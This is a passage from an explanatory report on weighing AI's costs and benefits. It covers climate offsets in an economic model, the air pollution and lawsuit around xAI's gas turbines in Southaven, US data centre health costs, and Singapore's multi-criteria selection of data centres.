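The loss on the fastest path is more than nine times as large in dollars, but counts for only half as much today. This probably helps explain why the optimal carbon tax for 2025 is $69 a tonne in DICE without the AI extension, $53 with modest AI growth and only $36 with an industrial revolution, even though the last path increases emissions the most. AI's help with adaptation also lowers the tax. By 2100, the fastest path has the highest tax, at $557.

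A lower discount rate gives more weight to both the growth that AI brings and its climate cost. With the low rate that Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review of climate economics, modest AI is worth 47% of consumption instead of 7.6%, and its climate cost is 15% instead of 1.6%. The climate cost rises proportionally more than the gain, so it offsets a larger share of it.

| Assumption, with weak climate policy | Share offset, AI like information technology | Share offset, AI like an industrial revolution |
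|---|---|---|
| Main results | 21% | 27% |
| Nordhaus's earlier discounting | 17% | 18% |
| Stern's discounting | 32% | 45% |
| Alternative damage estimate, lower | 5% | 25% |
| Alternative damage estimate, higher | 106% | 45% |

On the slower path, the estimate of climate damage matters even more than discounting. With the higher damage estimate, the costs of modest AI growth slightly exceed its benefits unless governments adopt a stronger climate policy. "About a fifth" is therefore a central case within a very wide range, and quoting it without that range would be misleading.

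### One household and one kind of AI

The model treats the world as a single average household, so it leaves out how income is distributed. AI-driven automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, raising capital's share by about five percentage points by 2100 on the faster path. This shift hurts nobody in the model because the same household earns both the wages and the profits. In reality, a translator who loses work may own no shares in the company that replaced them.

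This omission also weakens the case for heavy discounting. The discount rate rises with growth because future people are assumed to be richer, but the people climate change harms may not be. If a farmer's descendants earn no more than the farmer does today, growth is zero for them and only the 1.1% for impatience remains. A loss of $100 in a century then counts as $33 today, compared with 16 cents at the rate for the industrial revolution path. Using the average growth rate for this family would therefore understate their loss by a factor of about 200.

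The model also has only one kind of AI. A dollar's worth of AI has the same effect on growth and emissions whether a hospital uses it to read mammograms or an oil company uses it to find a new field. The model doesn't treat energy as a separate industry either, so it can't show the effects of cheaper oil. Welfare depends only on consumption, so the model doesn't separately count a healthy year of life or the fun of a silly video.

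An assessor therefore shouldn't deduct a fifth of the benefits of a particular AI use to account for climate damage. The right deduction is close to zero for mammography and more than the entire benefit for the extra barrels in the oil example.

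## Who bears the costs: the xAI data centre in Memphis

A model with one average household can't show whether the people who gain from AI also bear its costs. At Colossus 2, a data centre in south Memphis, Tennessee, they are mostly different people. Elon Musk's company xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, there. The electricity comes from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, close to people's homes. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI.)

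### Sixty-nine temporary turbines

Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity as soon as xAI wanted it, so the company brought in portable turbines. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) explains that Mississippi doesn't require an air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year. State officials decided that turbines on trailers qualified for this exemption.

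xAI started with 18 gas turbines in the summer of 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, counted 27 when it sued in April 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, took the figure of 59 from regulators' emails. By the end of July the state counted 69. Together, those 69 turbines could produce 1,775 megawatts, about as much as Mississippi's largest power plants.

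In March 2026 the state also approved a permanent gas plant on the same site. Its permit requires continuous monitoring and selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. The temporary turbines don't have to meet either requirement, though 14 of them have SCR. In Memphis, the permit for the company's older data centre, Colossus 1, does require SCR on its turbines.

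The company has agreed with the state to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It had shut off 11 by the end of August (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2026, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*). But the cleanest turbines, those with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), have to be removed first. Their permission ends in December 2026, while most of the others can stay until some time between March and July 2027.

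### What satellites measured and what models estimated

Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles, and researchers link one of them, nitrogen dioxide, to childhood asthma. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings around the site from April to July 2026 with readings for the same days and hours in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines had risen by about half relative to areas 10 to 20 km away. None of the 655 other US urban locations the researchers checked had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020.

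The increase grew as more turbines arrived, and it spread downwind. Two older gas plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase. This is strong evidence that the turbines are responsible.

The satellite data are weaker evidence about what people breathe, because satellites measure nitrogen dioxide through the whole lower atmosphere rather than at street level. The nearest official monitor is 25 km away, and federal records through May had no 2026 data from it. Nobody can tell from official measurements whether the air around the turbines meets the federal limit.

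| | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in nitrogen dioxide within 5 km | About half | Satellite measurements |
| People living in the hotspot | 116,000, two-thirds of them in Tennessee | Satellite map and census |
| Nitrogen oxides emitted | 1,900 tonnes a year | Estimate from turbine records and emission rates |
| Early deaths | 4.4 a year | Air quality and health models |
| Value of those deaths | $49 million a year | Deaths multiplied by a standard value |

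Of the people in the hotspot, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. The poverty rate is 18% in the surrounding Tennessee county and 10% in the Mississippi one.

The plaintiffs' emissions figures are higher. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that they allege over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The gap may be partly because permit disputes often concern what a plant could emit at full power, while Qiang and colleagues estimated how much the turbines actually ran.

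### From exhaust to dollars

To put a price on air pollution, researchers first estimate the emissions. An air quality model then calculates how much they raise the concentration of fine particles in each place. The next step uses studies that have followed large groups of people for years to estimate how much that rise increases the risk of death. For small changes,

extra deaths = usual deaths × risk factor × rise in concentration

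In a town where 1,000 people die each year, a rise in fine particles of 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre would cause an estimated 0.64 to 1.13 extra deaths a year. These estimates use the low and high risk factors in the EPA's COBRA model, 0.00639 and 0.01133.

The last step multiplies the number of expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $110 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11 million to prevent one expected death. Qiang and colleagues' figures imply about the same value. At $11 million a death, the pollution costs the town between $7 million and $12 million a year, though the calculation doesn't identify anyone who died from the pollution.

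The estimate for Southaven is probably too low. A second air quality model gave 6.0 deaths a year instead of 4.4, and a risk factor from a more recent study gave 8.5. None of these figures includes deaths from ozone, from breathing nitrogen dioxide, or from particles that the turbines emit directly.

The $49 million is also a poor measure of the harm to people living nearby. Fine particles take hours to form and can travel a long way, so only about half of the estimated deaths occur within 150 km. Tennessee has 35% of them, Mississippi 18% and other states 47%. The $49 million also excludes noise, which the neighbours complain about most.

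### The health cost of all US data centres

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, used COBRA to estimate the damage from all US data centres. They divided the grid into 14 regions and attributed power station emissions to data centres in proportion to their share of each region's electricity use. They then added emissions from backup diesel generators, assuming these emit 10% of what their permits allow.

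For 2023 they estimate 433 deaths and a health cost of $6.7 billion, or 44% of what the data centres' electricity cost. For 2028 they project a health cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion, depending on growth. The average household's share in 2023 was $47, but in the worst-affected county it was about seven times as much. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help power data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

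These figures have several weaknesses, some of which the researchers point out themselves:

- COBRA is a simplified screening model, and its emissions projections reflect regulations as of May 2018.
- Data on generators come from Virginia, and the researchers apply them to every other state.
- An average share of a region's pollution isn't the same as the pollution that one more data centre adds. The extra electricity may come from a coal plant that would otherwise have closed, or from a new gas plant.
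- The estimates cover all computing, from email to film streaming, and leave out the manufacture of chips.

Han and colleagues warn against using their results to support or oppose a particular project. The national total is a better reason to measure the problem than to conclude that any one data centre does much harm.

They also found that low carbon emissions don't guarantee low health costs. When they simulated moving computing between one company's 13 US locations, minimising carbon cut emissions by 7% but raised health costs by 3%. Choosing locations by health and electricity costs instead cut health costs by 26% and barely changed emissions.

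### The arguments for and against the turbines

Gaffney interviewed Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the turbines with her husband and children in a house that cost $79,000. The noise is like a plane that takes off and never leaves, and the children say it keeps them awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. Other residents have sued separately over the noise, saying they have lost sleep and their homes have lost value.

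Besides raising health concerns, the NAACP argues that dozens of turbines in one place are a power plant, which needs a permit under the Clean Air Act. xAI replies that the turbines are temporary mobile units and exempt from those rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

The company can fairly say that it had written approval from the state, that the turbines are a stopgap until the permanent plant is ready, and that it built a $7 million sound wall. Generating its own power may also save other electricity customers some money. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that in Louisiana, the utility Entergy has backed away from promises that its customers won't pay for a huge data centre project's power infrastructure.

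The company's best argument may be that taking the same electricity from the grid might have moved the harm without reducing it. Qiang and colleagues found that, per unit of electricity, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much damage to health as the grid's. But much of the grid's damage comes from the sulphur dioxide and soot of coal plants, and when those pollutants are counted too, the turbines do about as much harm as the grid. Even so, the argument doesn't justify running turbines without SCR, since turbines with SCR do less harm than the grid in every model the researchers tried.

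Supporters also point to the $20 billion investment in the data centre. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, told the court that "vital state and national interests" were at stake. A Pentagon official testified that Grok is one of only four proprietary AI models advanced enough for national security work.

Southaven has also benefited. Strebig (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* that the company gave the city 69 acres of land and $40 million for new facilities in exchange for a 51-acre police training site, where the company plans to build another data centre. Alderman Charlie Hoots called the deal "an offer the city couldn't really refuse", but he voted against the design because so much at the site was still unfinished.

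Companies also promise jobs and tax revenue, but an assessor should count only what the project adds. A builder who would otherwise have worked on a warehouse gains only the difference in pay, and any tax breaks the city gives to attract the project should be subtracted from the total. Taxes on the building go to governments in Tennessee and taxes on the turbines go to governments in Mississippi, so neither state's officials have much reason to weigh the whole project. For water and grid capacity, the assessor should likewise count what the neighbours have to go without or pay extra for.

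The courts have not yet decided whether the company broke the law. In June 2026, the US Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it had no power to end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

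On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that she confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. According to *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), she also wrote that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She thereby rejected the main reason the state gave for not requiring permits.

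### Why nobody has a reason to pay for the filter

Fitting SCR to all the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. Whether it is worth the money depends on whose health counts and for how long. Qiang and colleagues compared the costs and benefits of fitting it to a new turbine:

| Damage counted | Period | Benefit for each $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 1 year | $0.18 |
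| All states | 2 years | $0.33–0.34 |
| All states | 30 years | $1.49–1.62 |
| Mississippi only | 30 years | $0.27–0.29 |

SCR is a good investment over the turbine's whole life, but a state will reject it if it considers only a one-year stay, or if it counts only its own residents, however long the turbine stays. The turbine can then be moved to another place, where officials may reject SCR for the same reason. In South Australia, the government installed nine turbines as an emergency power plant in 2017. By 2022, they had been moved to two other power stations on 25-year leases.

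Even if each official in such a chain calculated correctly, the turbine could still run for 30 years without a filter that is worth its cost. Qiang and colleagues therefore want emission standards to apply to the turbine wherever it operates. That seems better than asking each state to be more generous to its neighbours.

### Compensation and distributional weights

A conventional cost-benefit total would probably favour the data centre. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Qiang and colleagues estimate that turbines without SCR cause about $38,000 a year in health damage per megawatt, less than 0.4% of that revenue. The net benefit is smaller than the revenue because chips and staff cost money, but even a small profit would exceed the estimated health damage.

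This wouldn't help Logsdon. As with the benefits chatbot, a positive total doesn't mean that the winners pay the losers. Compensation is a payment that makes up for all or part of a loss. Distributional weights instead make a dollar count for more in the total when a poorer person gains or loses it.

Suppose a data centre brings $10 million of benefits to rich users and costs its poor neighbours $6 million. In the last column, each dollar the neighbours lose counts double.

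| | Rich users | Poor neighbours | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | +$10 million | −$6 million | +$4 million | −$2 million |
| Users pay neighbours $2 million | +$8 million | −$4 million | +$4 million | $0 |
| Users pay neighbours $6 million | +$4 million | $0 | +$4 million | +$4 million |

If the neighbours aren't compensated, the project is a net gain when all dollars count equally and a net loss when the neighbours' dollars count double. The unweighted total is $4 million in every row, so it doesn't show whether the neighbours were compensated.

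The weight decides the result, so it needs a justification. One justification is that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, which is also a reason for discounting future damage. The climate model in the previous section used a value of 1.35 for this effect. With the same value, a dollar counts twice as much for a household with 60% of another's income as it does for the other household. If Logsdon's husband works full time and his wage is the family's only income, they have about $43,700 a year, and a dollar would count twice as much for them as for a household on about $73,000. The gap between those incomes isn't extreme, so a weight of 2 isn't radical.

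Assessors should be careful when applying such weights to deaths. Official estimates usually value every death equally, which already gives poor people's lives more weight than their willingness to pay would, because they can afford to pay less to avoid a risk. Doubling that value for poor people would treat a poor person's life as worth twice a rich person's, which is not the purpose of the weight. The weight makes more sense for losses such as a fall in the value of a house.

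Compensation doesn't require anyone to agree on a weight, but it has to reach the people who lose. Southaven's $40 million was partly payment for land, and it will fund city facilities rather than compensate neighbours for lost sleep. The deal also gives nothing to residents of Tennessee, who bear an estimated $17 million a year of the health damage, compared with $9 million in Mississippi. Nobody can compensate a person who dies, or identify which deaths the turbines caused, so for the health damage, at least, prevention seems better than compensation.

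### The UN's report on local costs

In June 2026, the United Nations University published a report on the same problem at a global scale. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries with many data centres gain jobs, tax revenue and security capabilities, while people who live near the sites may face water shortages, pressure on land and air pollution. Only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI, and more than 90% of these centres are in the United States and China. Most other countries avoid the local damage but depend on foreign companies for computing.

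AI also harms some countries that host no data centres. Mining for chips and batteries often takes place where environmental protection is weak. AI hardware could also produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the report, low-income countries are expected to process much of it.

The report's best-documented local case is Ireland. Data centres used 21% of the country's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015, and more than all its urban households combined. The grid operator has stopped approving new connections around Dublin until 2028. The press release also mentions Uruguay, where plans for a data centre that would use a lot of water coincided with a drought in 2023 that made Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink. The data centre was still being planned, so it can't have caused that shortage,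 but residents had good reason to worry about its effect on future ones.

Aczel and colleagues warn that cutting carbon can shift the burden elsewhere. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts electricity's carbon footprint by 70% on average, but multiplies its water footprint by more than 30 and its land footprint by 100. They don't put a value on the gains or on damage to health, so their report can't show whether a particular town is better or worse off overall. Kaveh Madani, who led the work, said it was "not a case against artificial intelligence".

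Their recommendation that assessments cover a project's cumulative effect would have helped in Southaven. Mississippi reviewed each temporary turbine separately and left all of them out of its review of the permanent plant.

### Dividing the harm among thousands of uses

An assessor judging a single use of Grok has to assign it a share of the harm from the turbines. Qiang and colleagues' emission rates imply that the turbines generate roughly 5 billion kWh a year, so the $49 million of harm comes to about 1 cent per kWh. A chatbot answer that takes 0.3 watt-hours would account for 0.0003 cents, and a 90 watt-hour video clip for 0.09 cents, well below the 2 cents of damage from the clip's carbon emissions.

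Since the data centre trains Grok, much of the harm should be divided among all later uses of the model. That requires a guess about its total use, as with the training emissions in the AI effects scene.

The assessor also has to choose how to divide the harm among the data centre's customers. Suppose a data centre does $10 million of damage a year, and a hospital service accounts for 10% of its electricity and 40% of its revenue. The hospital's share is $1 million by electricity and $4 million by revenue. Electricity use is more directly linked to the pollution, but revenue may be closer to the reason the company built the data centre. A third method is to estimate how much damage would stop if the hospital left. If another customer took over the chips, none would. The same could be true of every customer, in which case this method would assign none of the $10 million to anyone.

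Whichever method the assessor picks, a single answer or video will account for a tiny share of the harm, even if the neighbours' losses are counted double. Almost no use that people value would fail a cost-benefit test because of the turbines. But the 116,000 people living in the hotspot breathe the pollution from all the uses together. Decisions about the power plant can reduce that harm much more effectively than decisions about individual uses.

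The people who make those decisions usually don't know what the computers will do. An air permit sets the same pollution limits whether the chips are used to design drugs or draw cartoons. In September, Southaven approved the design of the new data centre as a 660,000-square-foot "data storage warehouse". Some governments, such as Singapore's, choose between proposed data centres, but Hoots told Strebig that he wished Southaven had an ordinance on them at all.

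In the lawsuit, the federal government has argued that national security depends on Grok. To weigh this claim, a court would need to know how much of the computing defence work requires. Turbines with SCR supplied about 22% of the fleet's electricity from April to July and emitted 2% of its nitrogen oxides. If defence work needs less than that 22%, the company could have powered it with those turbines alone, but it may need far more if it depends on training ever larger versions of Grok.

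## Scoring without a common unit: Singapore's selection of data centres

In Singapore, data centre operators compete for limited capacity, whereas Mississippi's regulators never had to compare xAI's turbines with another project that wanted the same resources. Singapore's government judges the operators' proposals on several criteria and doesn't publish a dollar total of the kind cost-benefit analysis produces.

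### Competing for megawatts

Singapore is a small island with few renewable energy sources. In 2019 the government paused the growth of data centres, which the Economic Development Board (EDB) describes as heavy users of land, water and energy. By 2021 Singapore had more than 70 data centres, with about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity. After a review, the trade minister announced in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) that the government would be "more selective" about new ones.

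EDB and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) have since held two competitive rounds. The criteria in the table come from IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) and EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.25 means cooling and other overheads add 25% to the computing equipment's energy use.

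| | Pilot round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Energy efficiency | PUE of 1.3 or better | PUE of 1.25 or better |
| Green building certificate | Green Mark Platinum | Green Mark Platinum |
| Green energy | Plans invited, no minimum share | At least 50% |
| Economic contribution | Investment, business spending, research | The same, plus training and help for local companies |
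| Strategic value | Digital connections with other countries | The same, plus resilience and AI |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |

The agencies received more than 20 proposals each time. According to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*, the pilot's winners stood out for their international connections and wider economic contribution. The latest round ended on 21 August 2026, when each winner provisionally received 50 MW. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) reports that all four promised to exceed the environmental minimums. They will build on Jurong Island, where a government agency is developing a low-carbon data centre park. EDB and IMDA will consider in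 18 to 24 months whether to hold another round, so a third is unlikely before 2028.

Even without a formula, the choice of criteria can favour some companies. When the pilot opened, the analyst Jabez Tan said in DCD's *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers* that the emphasis on connectivity seemed to suit operators such as Equinix and Digital Realty. He expected companies that build for the large cloud providers to find it harder to stand out. Equinix won in both rounds and Digital Realty in the second, but the criteria didn't exclude large cloud providers, since Microsoft also won in the pilot.

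The competition covers only new capacity. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, puts the national total at more than 1,600 MW, including the latest awards. Those awards make up about an eighth of the total. A law that parliament passed on 7 October 2026 will also cover older sites. Any data centre whose computing equipment needs at least 3 MW will have to get a licence and meet a PUE limit, which the government hasn't set yet.

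A company could win the competition with a plan it can't carry out. For example, low-carbon hydrogen counts towards the 50% green energy requirement, but in 2022 a property consultant told DCD that hydrogen wasn't yet available for running data centres. According to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, the law will also let the government enforce winners' green energy and economic commitments as licence conditions.

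### What the published criteria leave out

The environmental criteria are the most precise. Improving PUE from 1.3 to 1.25 cuts the electricity for the same computing by about 4%. But PUE doesn't show whether the computing equipment itself wastes energy, so a hall full of idle servers can have a good PUE. The agencies therefore also require efficient equipment and measures to keep it in use. They consider water efficiency too, according to a minister's reply in MDDI (2026), though the published summaries give no limit for it.

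Ratios and percentages don't limit total emissions. If the new data centres ran at full power with exactly half green energy, they would draw at least 100 MW of ordinary electricity. At 0.4 kg of CO2e per kWh, that would cause about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year, or $70 million of damage at $200 a tonne. The winners have promised more than half, so the real figure should be lower. But IMDA's *Green DC Roadmap* aims for at least 300 MW of extra capacity in the near term. The minister said that Singapore has no predetermined upper limit, but that growth has to fit its resources and long-term environmental commitments.

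The published criteria have no separate social heading. The closest criterion, training, appears under economic contributions. The summaries don't mention noise, air pollution near homes, electricity bills, privacy or the treatment of workers who make the hardware. Other laws may cover some of these, but a company gains nothing in the competition by doing better than those laws require. Building on an industrial island should at least spare people the kind of noise that residents near the turbines in Southaven complain about.

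Singapore uses the criteria to rank data centres and the companies that run them. Like Mississippi's air permits, the criteria don't distinguish between AI uses. This would be hard to change, because a data centre can run for decades and its customers may change every year.

Neither the published criteria nor the announcements of the winners give any weights or scores. EDB says only that the agencies assess applications "holistically". An outsider therefore can't tell whether a proposal with 80% green energy lost to one with 55% and a larger research budget.

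The agencies can reasonably defend not publishing an exact formula, because applicants would design their proposals to fit it and officials couldn't reward a good idea that it missed. They could instead publish the scores after choosing the winners, which would teach applicants in the next round something but would also inform everyone else.

Some members of parliament want more evidence of the benefits. Victor Lye asked whether Singapore can measure the economic and strategic value it actually gets from every megawatt, according to CNA's *Victor Lye on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). Value per megawatt is the right measure when capacity is scarce. A project worth $90 million that needs 50 MW brings $1.8 million per megawatt, while one worth $60 million that needs 20 MW brings $3 million. Choosing the $90 million project would waste capacity if other good projects could use the 30 MW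 that the smaller one leaves free.

### Turning three proposals into a ranking

Multi-criteria analysis makes this kind of judgement explicit. Suppose a government has room for one data centre and receives three proposals. A would run mostly on green energy. B would serve hospitals and schools and train local people, but would burn a lot of gas. C would bring in the most investment.

The assessor first chooses the criteria, which should cover everything important without counting anything twice. Overlaps are easy to miss, as they are in a dollar total. Csernovszky and Szalmane Csete, in *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability*, describe how AI could improve transport, which would reduce emissions and clean the air. Cleaner air would in turn improve health and so lower medical costs. An assessor who scores cleaner air, better health and lower costs separately may count one improvement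 three times.

The next step is to measure each proposal against the counterfactual. If Singapore rejects a data centre, the company may build it in a neighbouring country, and the emissions would move abroad rather than disappear, as with the imported Blu-ray disc. Lee reports that during the debate on the new law, some members of parliament worried that stricter rules would send investment to regional rivals. An assessor who counts that lost investment should also count the emissions that move with it.

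The assessor then has to put tonnes, jobs and dollars on a common scale. Thelisson, Mika and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Responsible AI Use*, list several ways to do this, including ranking the options and rescaling them between the best and the worst. For a measure such as PUE, where lower is better, rescaling to a score out of ten works like this:

score = 10 × (worst − value) ÷ (worst − best)

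If the best proposal has a PUE of 1.20 and the worst has 1.25, they score 10 and 0, although their energy use differs by only about 4%. If someone then submits a proposal with a PUE of 1.45, the proposal with 1.25 scores 8 instead of 0. A proposal with no chance of winning can therefore change which of the others wins. Fixing the ends of the scale in advance avoids this. If a PUE of 1.5 always scores 0 and a PUE of 1.0 always scores 10, the two original proposals score 6 and 5 whoever else applies.

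Finally, the assessor gives each criterion a weight, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. With weights of 50% for the environment and 25% each for society and the economy, A gets

0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25

The scores below are invented. The last three columns show the totals with different weights, in the order environment, society, economy.

| Proposal | Environment | Society | Economy | Equal weights | 50/25/25 | 20/20/60 |
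|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5.67 | **6.25** | 5.40 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 | **6.00** | 5.50 | 5.60 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5.67 | 5.50 | **7.00** |

Each proposal wins under one set of weights, although the proposals themselves stay the same. An official who wants C to win can give the economy a weight of 60%, and the resulting total of 7.00 will look like a finding.

### How easily the winner changes

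A sensitivity test shows that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of weights, which could reasonably have been different. B ranks first with equal weights, but A ranks first with weights of 40/30/30 and C with 30/30/40. Of all possible combinations of weights, B ranks first in 41%, C in 31% and A in 28%.

The ranking is just as sensitive to the scores. If B's score for society were 8 instead of 9, all three proposals would tie on equal weights, and two careful assessors could easily differ by a point on how much a data centre helps hospitals and schools. Reporting that B beat A by 6.00 to 5.67 would therefore be false precision, because the decimals come from averaging rough judgements. It would be more honest to say that the three proposals are close and that the choice depends on priorities. If one proposal won with nearly all plausible weights and scores, assessors would not need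 to agree on the exact values.

Weights can also be translated into prices, which makes them easier to judge. Suppose that one environmental point stands for 10,000 tonnes of CO2e and one economic point for $1 million. Equal weights make the two points equally valuable, which puts a tonne at $100. Environmental, social and economic weights of 50/25/25 put it at $200, and weights of 20/20/60 at about $33. Someone who chooses multi-criteria analysis to avoid pricing carbon therefore still sets a price, possibly without knowing what it is.

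In a weighted total, a very high score can make up for a very low one. A proposal that scored 0 for the environment and 10 for everything else would average 6.67 on equal weights and beat all three proposals. An assessor can prevent this by setting a minimum requirement, such as an environmental score of at least 5, which excludes B however much good it does for society. A and C then tie on equal weights, so the minimum doesn't choose between them. Requiring at least 5 on every criterion would exclude all three.

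Another option is to multiply the scores and take the cube root, which gives a geometric mean, so the proposal with a zero gets a total of zero. This penalises very uneven proposals without a sharp cut-off, but B would still win with equal weights, at 5.65 against 5.43 for A and 5.13 for C.

Minimum requirements suit consent or protection from dangerous pollution, but they are harder to justify where a small change has only a small effect. B fails the environmental minimum and C passes it, although their scores are one point apart and the assessor could be wrong by that much. Singapore applies its minimums to measured quantities, PUE and green energy, which at least removes the guesswork in the score.

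Singapore's cut-off of 50% green energy can still exclude the better project. A data centre that draws 60 MW with 50% green energy meets the requirement and uses 30 MW of ordinary electricity. One that draws 40 MW with 49% green energy fails, even if it does the same work with only 20.4 MW of ordinary electricity. A limit on emissions per unit of computing would treat these two more sensibly, though it would be harder to check.

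### Longer lists of criteria

Singapore's published criteria fit on a couple of pages. *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much fuller list for AI systems, with 19 criteria and 67 more specific indicators to check. The list is based on 112 academic publications, eight existing assessment schemes and workshops with experts.

| Area | Criteria | Indicators | Examples |
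|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 6 | 11 | Clear responsibility, a way to complain |
| Social | 6 | 23 | Tests for discrimination, users' control of their data, no addictive design |
| Ecological | 4 | 22 | Carbon footprint, hardware recycling, effects on consumption |
| Economic | 3 | 11 | Fair wages, access to code, support for small companies |

Some of these, such as hardware recycling and the wages of people along the supply chain, would be easy to add to a data centre competition. Others, such as whether a customer's hiring software discriminates, would not be easy to add, because the owner of the building can't answer for them.

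The 67 indicators have no stated weights, but an assessor who adds up the ticks weights them equally, probably without noticing. Ecological matters then make up 33% of the total and governance 16%. If every criterion counted equally instead, ecological matters would make up 21% and governance 32%.

Many indicators also record what a company does about a problem rather than how bad the problem is. A company gets credit for having a code of conduct, although Rohde and colleagues also recommend an internal body to monitor whether staff follow it. No indicator measures how much a system improves its users' health or how much they enjoy it, so a cancer screening tool and a cat video generator could get the same marks if their developers were equally careful. The list is useful for identifying harms that assessors might forget, but they can't use it to judge whether a use is worth having.

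Rohde and colleagues tried out a questionnaire with four organisations that develop AI. They agreed not to publish the data, so the examples in their paper are fictitious. They then turned the questionnaire into an online self-assessment that has up to 66 questions and awards points in ten groups.

Thelisson and colleagues go further and publish the weights for their Digital and Green Index, which scores companies by their answers to a questionnaire. Environmental matters count for 50%, social for 20%, governance for 15% and the company's overall sustainability strategy for 15%. The index gives no separate weight to economic benefits.

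Climate makes up half of the environmental score, and so 25% of the whole index. Biodiversity makes up 5% of the environmental score and 2.5% of the index, so a company that scored 0 on biodiversity and 10 on everything else would still get 9.75. Health and well-being make up less than 7% of the index, and the category covers only the company's own employees. If xAI took the questionnaire, its neighbours' asthma would count mainly through the pollution category, which makes up 5% of the index and covers things like monitoring and plans to reduce pollution.

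Thelisson and colleagues accept that their weights may seem arbitrary, and they would like studies to justify them. Readers can at least see and change these weights, which they cannot do with Singapore's. But in 2023 the index was a proof-of-concept application, and its designers had left case studies for later. Neither their paper nor Rohde and colleagues' gives scores for a real AI use, whereas Singapore has used its much shorter list to award about 280 MW of capacity.

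### Who should choose the weights

Data can't show which weights are right, so someone has to choose them. Operators know their projects best and have the most to gain from favourable weights. In Singapore, officials choose the weights. Voters can in principle hold the government responsible for that choice, but this is hard if they can't see the weights.

Singapore could avoid choosing weights by auctioning the capacity, which might appeal to people who would rather price harms than rank uses. But even if bidders had to meet strict minimum requirements, a hospital service could lose to an advertising company that bid more.

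Rohde and colleagues argue that society has to negotiate which criteria should take priority. General surveys about AI are a poor substitute for this, because someone who likes AI in general may still think that animated cats waste electricity, and someone who dislikes it may want it to check their mammogram. Csernovszky and Szalmane Csete cite figures from 2022 to 2024 in which more than 80% of people in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with less than 40% in the United States, the Netherlands and Belgium. The gap suggests that weights chosen in one country may not suit another.

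A more useful survey would describe particular uses, with their energy needs and likely benefits, and ask people to divide a fixed amount of electricity among those uses. A citizens' panel, chosen at random to resemble the population, could spend several days questioning doctors, operators and people who live near data centres before deciding. Its members would be better informed than survey respondents, though the organisers could influence them by choosing the witnesses.

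Asking the panel "How important is the environment, from 1 to 10?" is a bad way to set weights, because the answer should depend on how much the proposals differ. If they differ by only 100 tonnes of emissions a year but by 1,000 jobs, someone who cares deeply about the climate can sensibly give the environment a low weight. Decision analysts therefore describe the worst and best result on each criterion and ask which improvement from worst to best matters most, a method called swing weighting. The panel should see these results but not which proposals they belong to, or members may pick weights that suit their favourite.

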